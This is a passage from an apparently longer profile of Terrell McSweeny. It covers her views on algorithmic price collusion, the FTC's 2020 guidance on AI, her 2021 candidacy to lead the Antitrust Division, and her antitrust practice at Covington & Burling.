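In the model, customers are always worse off when the algorithms' mistakes are more alike. Companies sometimes prefer a less accurate algorithm because it resembles their competitor's. Jo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat such a choice as evidence of collusion, since it makes little sense for a company acting alone. The main results come from a market with two sellers and two possible prices, so they don't show how large the effect is in practice. But the findings weaken McSweeny's reassurance, which applies to agreements that someone has to police.

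### American law in late 2026

Federal law still depends largely on whether competitors have agreed, while some states have gone further. Agreeing to fix prices through software is illegal, but using the same software is not enough to prove an agreement. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim about hotels that subscribed to the same pricing service, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Sethi. The service's recommendations were not binding, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that the recommendations relied on competitors' sensitive information, according to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, settled a federal case in November 2025 without admitting liability. RealPage agreed not to market algorithms that use competitively sensitive data less than a year old or related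 to active leases, the law firm Wiggin and Dana reports. Since January 2026, California has banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to limit competition, according to Brumfield's *California Trains Its Sights on Algorithmic Collusion*. New York and Connecticut have restricted rent-setting software, and New York's law covers public as well as private data, according to Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*. But PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported in November that a federal judge has blocked part of the New York law. The judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law regulates protected speech, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*.

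### Manipulation, bots and a Bureau of Technology

In 2018 McSweeny turned from prices to the use of AI to manipulate and deceive people. *Psychographics, Predictive Analytics, Artificial Intelligence, & Bots* (McSweeny, 2018) began with news reports that the data of millions of people had been used without their knowledge to train targeting tools that might have manipulated voters. If the reports were true, she wrote, they exposed the limits of letting American companies largely regulate themselves on privacy and security. She thought that regulators, consumers and even the platforms might be seriously underestimating the risks.

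Her examples included technology that manipulates emotions, the rapid spread of false news, and "deepfakes", fake video or audio that puts one person's face on another. She also cited propaganda on social networks and the millions of fake comments that the Federal Communications Commission received while revising its open internet rules.

Some of these problems fit the FTC's powers better than others. A company that misleads people about how it uses their data is a typical Section 5 case, unlike a foreign government's propaganda campaign or an attempt to distort another agency's consultation. In her 2016 speech, McSweeny had favored sharing the work with other agencies and adopting narrow rules in key areas. She had also urged the incoming Trump administration to keep bringing technologists into government.

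McSweeny's most consistent proposal was for more technical expertise. The FTC had created the post of chief technologist in 2011 and the Office of Technology Research and Investigation in 2015. At Oxford, she called the office "just a first step" and predicted that technologists would play a growing part in cases about pricing algorithms and AI.

By May 2018, a month after leaving the FTC, McSweeny wanted a freestanding Bureau of Technology. Miller (2018), in *Standalone FTC tech bureau seen as good idea, but experts spot pitfalls*, reported a generally favorable but cautious response. That November, McSweeny said the existing technology office was part of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, which suggested that it worked mostly on consumer protection rather than competition. She asked the FTC to consider either an independent, fully staffed office for the chief technologist or a full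 bureau. She doubted that regulators could detect colluding algorithms without such technical expertise.

Rebecca Slaughter, who joined the FTC shortly after McSweeny left, supported the idea of a bureau, according to the National Law Review. In 2023 the commissioners voted unanimously to create an Office of Technology. Nguyen (2024), speaking for the FTC, described a team of software and privacy engineers, data journalists and product managers. The office resembled the smaller of McSweeny's two options, but it came five years later, and there is no clear evidence that her proposal led to it.

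## Private practice at Covington & Burling since 2018

In September 2018, about five months after leaving the FTC, McSweeny became a partner at Covington & Burling in Washington. She joined the firm's antitrust and competition law group and its data privacy and cybersecurity group. Covington's announcement called her "a recognized thought leader" on AI, financial technology and connected devices. Deborah Garza, who co-chaired the antitrust group, said that McSweeny's time at both antitrust agencies would help clients deal with investigations. Critics of the "revolving door" between government and corporate law firms later held her job at Covington against her.

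Two months after joining the firm, McSweeny was still publicly urging the FTC to hire more technologists. In December 2018, while remaining a partner at Covington, she became a distinguished fellow at Georgetown's Institute for Technology Law and Policy, which brings together policymakers, academics and technologists. *Georgetown Tech Hub Hires Ex-FTC Commish, Covington Atty* (Cole, 2018) reports that the fellowship involved writing articles, joining policy meetings and being available to the law school's students and staff. The other fellows included Gigi Sohn, a former adviser to the FCC chairman Tom Wheeler, and Richard Whitt, a former Google director.

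Georgetown's page about her lists her subjects as privacy, emerging technologies and the FTC. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' directory lists her as a member of the advisory council of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Neither page is dated, so it is unclear whether she still holds these positions.

### Explaining the FTC's guidance on AI

On 8 April 2020 the FTC published a blog post about companies using AI and algorithms to make decisions about people. McSweeny, Tiedrich and Chuang (2020), in *AI Update*, summarized it two days later. At the end of the year a law journal printed a version by McSweeny, Tiedrich and Pierce (2020), *FTC Provides Guidance on Use of AI and Algorithms*. The article explains the FTC's five principles: companies should be open about using AI, explain their decisions, treat people fairly, use sound data and models,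 and take responsibility for the results.

If a landlord uses software to screen tenants and rejects an applicant because of data from a credit reporting agency, the landlord must tell the applicant about the right to see and contest that information. This is required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that compile reports on people. The landlord should also be able to explain what data the software used and how it reached its decision. Removing ethnicity from the data does not rule out discrimination, because an applicant's neighborhood can serve as a proxy for it. The FTC therefore looks at the results as well as the data, and using a program that seems neutral can still be illegal if it discriminates in practice.

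Other advice was for companies that sell to the public or build AI for others. Companies should not pass a chatbot off as a person. A lender must tell customers if its software may cut their credit limits because of what they buy. A company that secretly collects sensitive data to feed an algorithm risks an FTC case. Developers should prevent misuse of their tools, for instance by setting terms of use or running the software on their own servers.

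Some of these points are legal duties, such as notifying a rejected tenant, and others are only FTC recommendations, such as asking how representative the data is before using an algorithm. McSweeny and her colleagues reported the agency's position and added little opinion of their own.

The guidance nevertheless overlaps with the "ethics by design" that McSweeny had proposed as a commissioner. She had also wanted a comprehensive federal privacy law then, whereas the 2020 article proposes no new legislation. The article was meant to help companies follow existing law, so the omission is weak evidence that she had changed her mind.

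### A candidate to lead the Antitrust Division

After Biden won the 2020 election, he had to choose a new head of the Antitrust Division, which had sued Google that October. According to The Intercept, Politico named three people in the running on 11 January 2021: McSweeny; Susan Davies, a corporate lawyer who had represented Facebook; and Jonathan Kanter, who represented opponents of Google, Apple and Amazon. The Intercept described McSweeny as the reputed front-runner.

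The main points in her favor were her experience at both antitrust agencies and her work for Biden in the Senate and the White House. People who knew her told The Intercept that she was an institutionalist, much like Biden, which would have appealed more to his advisers than to campaigners who wanted a break with the past.

The Intercept also reported that since leaving the FTC she had done "some signaling" that she was moving closer to the anti-monopoly movement, but it gave no examples. Her earlier work offers limited support for this. In 2017 she proposed tougher merger reviews, but the proposal depended on research showing that pricing software was helping companies coordinate, and she made it while still a commissioner.

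One critic, the American Economic Liberties Project, objected to her vote for the Seattle brief. Its executive director, Sarah Miller, also said that any Obama-era official who wanted the job should support the reforms the House antitrust subcommittee proposed in 2020 and reject the "consumer welfare" approach, which judges business conduct mainly by its effects on customers, especially through prices.

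McSweeny would have had trouble with the first part of that test. Her arguments about pricing algorithms had mostly concerned whether customers would pay more, and she had accepted that charging people different prices could sometimes help them. That approach is compatible with strict enforcement, since it can justify blocking a merger that would raise prices, but Miller wanted enforcers to abandon it altogether.

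The Revolving Door Project included McSweeny in a list of 13 "Big Tech allies" whom it said Biden should reject. It cited her votes on drug-company mergers and Covington's work for large corporations. It named technology companies that some others on the list had represented, including Facebook (Davies) and Amazon and Google (Renata Hesse, a former Justice Department official), but it named no such client for McSweeny. Her entry supported criticism of her merger record and choice of employer, but not the claim that she was an ally of Big Tech.

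Past corporate clients can also limit which cases an official can handle. Zephyr Teachout, a critic of the technology companies, argued that Hesse would probably have to recuse herself from the government's case against Google because she had worked for the company, leaving someone else to run the division's most important lawsuit. McSweeny might have faced similar conflicts, but her clients were not publicly known, so outsiders could not tell which cases they would have affected.

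Within a week, Hesse and Juan Arteaga, another former Justice Department official, had moved ahead of her. The American Prospect reported on 18 January that the job had long been McSweeny's if she wanted it, and that the change suggested she might not. Biden was reportedly also willing to create a White House post for her, coordinating antitrust policy between the FTC and the Justice Department. These accounts came from unnamed sources, but if they were right, her critics probably weren't what kept her from getting the job. That weekend, forty groups signed a letter urging Biden to avoid enforcers with ties to dominant companies, mainly in response to the reports about Hesse and Arteaga.

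Biden eventually chose Kanter, whose nomination the White House announced on 20 July 2021 (Fortune, 2021). By the time the Senate confirmed him, other critics of the big technology companies held senior posts, according to Winston & Strawn's *Senate Confirms Jonathan Kanter to Head DOJ Antitrust Division*. Lina Khan chaired the FTC, and Tim Wu advised Biden on technology and competition policy in a White House job similar to the one reportedly on offer to McSweeny.

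McSweeny stayed at Covington. Kanter had also been a partner at a large corporate law firm, Paul Weiss, before starting his own practice in 2020. Anti-monopoly campaigners supported him anyway, because he had represented companies that wanted the government to act against Google. They therefore objected less to corporate practice in general than to the side a lawyer had taken.

### Pricing algorithms again, from the companies' side

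In February 2024 McSweeny returned to pricing algorithms with three Covington colleagues, Brandon Gould, August Gweon and Cortlin Lannin. Their article, *Competition & Collusion in a World of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024), appeared in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle. They note that courts have long applied conventional antitrust principles to pricing software under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade, and Section 2, which bans monopolization. They add that advances in AI have made the software more capable and easier to obtain.

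As a commissioner, McSweeny had been more concerned with conduct that the Sherman Act might miss and only Section 5 might reach. Starting with the Sherman Act is compatible with that concern and makes sense for a lawyer advising companies. Customers can sue a company for breaking the Sherman Act, but only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so most of the immediate legal risk to a business comes from the Sherman Act.

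She had also asked researchers to find out when pricing software leads to coordination. In the same issue of the magazine, Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2024) argued in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that this depends on what the software does, and distinguished programs that predict demand from simpler ones that follow competitors' prices.

Better predictions can make collusion harder to sustain. Suppose two sellers keep prices high and evenly split the profits, which total $300 on a busy day and $100 on a quiet one, with busy and quiet days equally common. If a seller can't predict demand, undercutting its rival for a day brings in about $200 on average instead of its usual $100, a gain of $100. With an accurate forecast, it can wait for a busy day and take $300 instead of $150, a gain of $150. If the price war that follows would cost it $120, the seller has a reason to cheat only when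 it has the forecast.

This simple example leaves out another effect in their model. Good forecasts also help sellers set more profitable prices, which may leave customers better or worse off. Forecasts undermine collusion only when sellers care enough about future profits to cooperate at first, but not enough to resist a well-timed price cut.

Miklós-Thal, Tucker and a colleague found a more worrying result when they studied software that follows competitors' prices. They ran a two-week market simulation with business students at the University of Rochester. Each market had three sellers, who could not make an agreement because they did not know their competitors' identities. Every student sold in two markets at once. In one, they had to enter all their prices by hand. In the other, they could also use rules to match, undercut or exceed a competitor's price, within limits they chose.

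Prices were above the competitive level in both kinds of market, but they were higher where students could use the rules. The gap grew in the second week, which suggests the students were learning to use them. "Match the lowest price" was the most popular rule, followed by "undercut the lowest price". Three sellers who undercut one another would quickly drive prices down, but the students often set minimum prices to prevent this. They also understood that competitors would follow a price cut, so they had less reason to make one.

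That is the mechanism McSweeny described at Oxford, and it needed no AI in this experiment. The students chose the rules, and the software applied them. The experiment was small, and students in a simulation may not behave like companies with real money at stake. Tucker also disclosed that she had consulted for many technology companies. Still, a company's basic price-matching tool may threaten competition more than its sophisticated forecasting software does.

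Good legal advice can therefore differ from what is good for customers. If three retailers independently choose to match the lowest price, they have made no agreement, even if all of them end up charging more. A lawyer can properly tell one of them that its pricing rule is probably legal. An FTC commissioner can respond with merger review or Section 5 of the FTC Act, but a company's lawyer can't.

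### Her current work and title

According to Covington's profile of her, McSweeny defends companies when the Antitrust Division investigates their mergers or business conduct, and when the FTC investigates possible violations of competition or consumer protection law. She also advises companies on how to avoid legal trouble, including on the rules that apply to AI, pricing, automated decisions, advertising and subscriptions.

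AI is much more prominent in the profile than in the firm's 2018 announcement, where it was one of several subjects she was known for. McSweeny now works with clients' legal, technical and business teams while they design, test and deploy AI and other automated systems, and she helps them manage the risks afterwards. The profile also lists geopolitical risk, which the announcement did not mention.

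This is close to the "ethics by design" she had favored at the FTC. But a commissioner's job is to protect the public, while a lawyer in private practice manages the client's legal risk. The two jobs overlap when the law forbids the harm, as with software that discriminates against an ethnic group, but they can diverge over personalized prices. At Oxford, McSweeny warned that algorithms might mean "higher prices for certain groups of customers", a line that *Price Bots* (2021), published by the consulting firm Brattle, later quoted. Charging those customers more is often legal, and a company may want advice on how to do it safely.

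The profile names no clients or cases, so there is little public evidence of how she handles such conflicts or what her advice has changed. Chambers, a guide that ranks lawyers, commends her work on "a wide array of antitrust disputes" without naming any. It ranks her in Band 5 for antitrust in the District of Columbia (Band 1 is the highest).

Her present title is also uncertain. She joined Covington as a partner and still held that title in the 2020 article, but the firm's profile of her gives no title. The privacy association's directory lists her as "Senior Of Counsel", while the biography in the same entry calls her a partner. "Of counsel" normally describes an experienced lawyer who has a continuing relationship with a firm but is not a partner. The directory may combine a newer title with an older biography, but the entry is undated, so this is only a guess.
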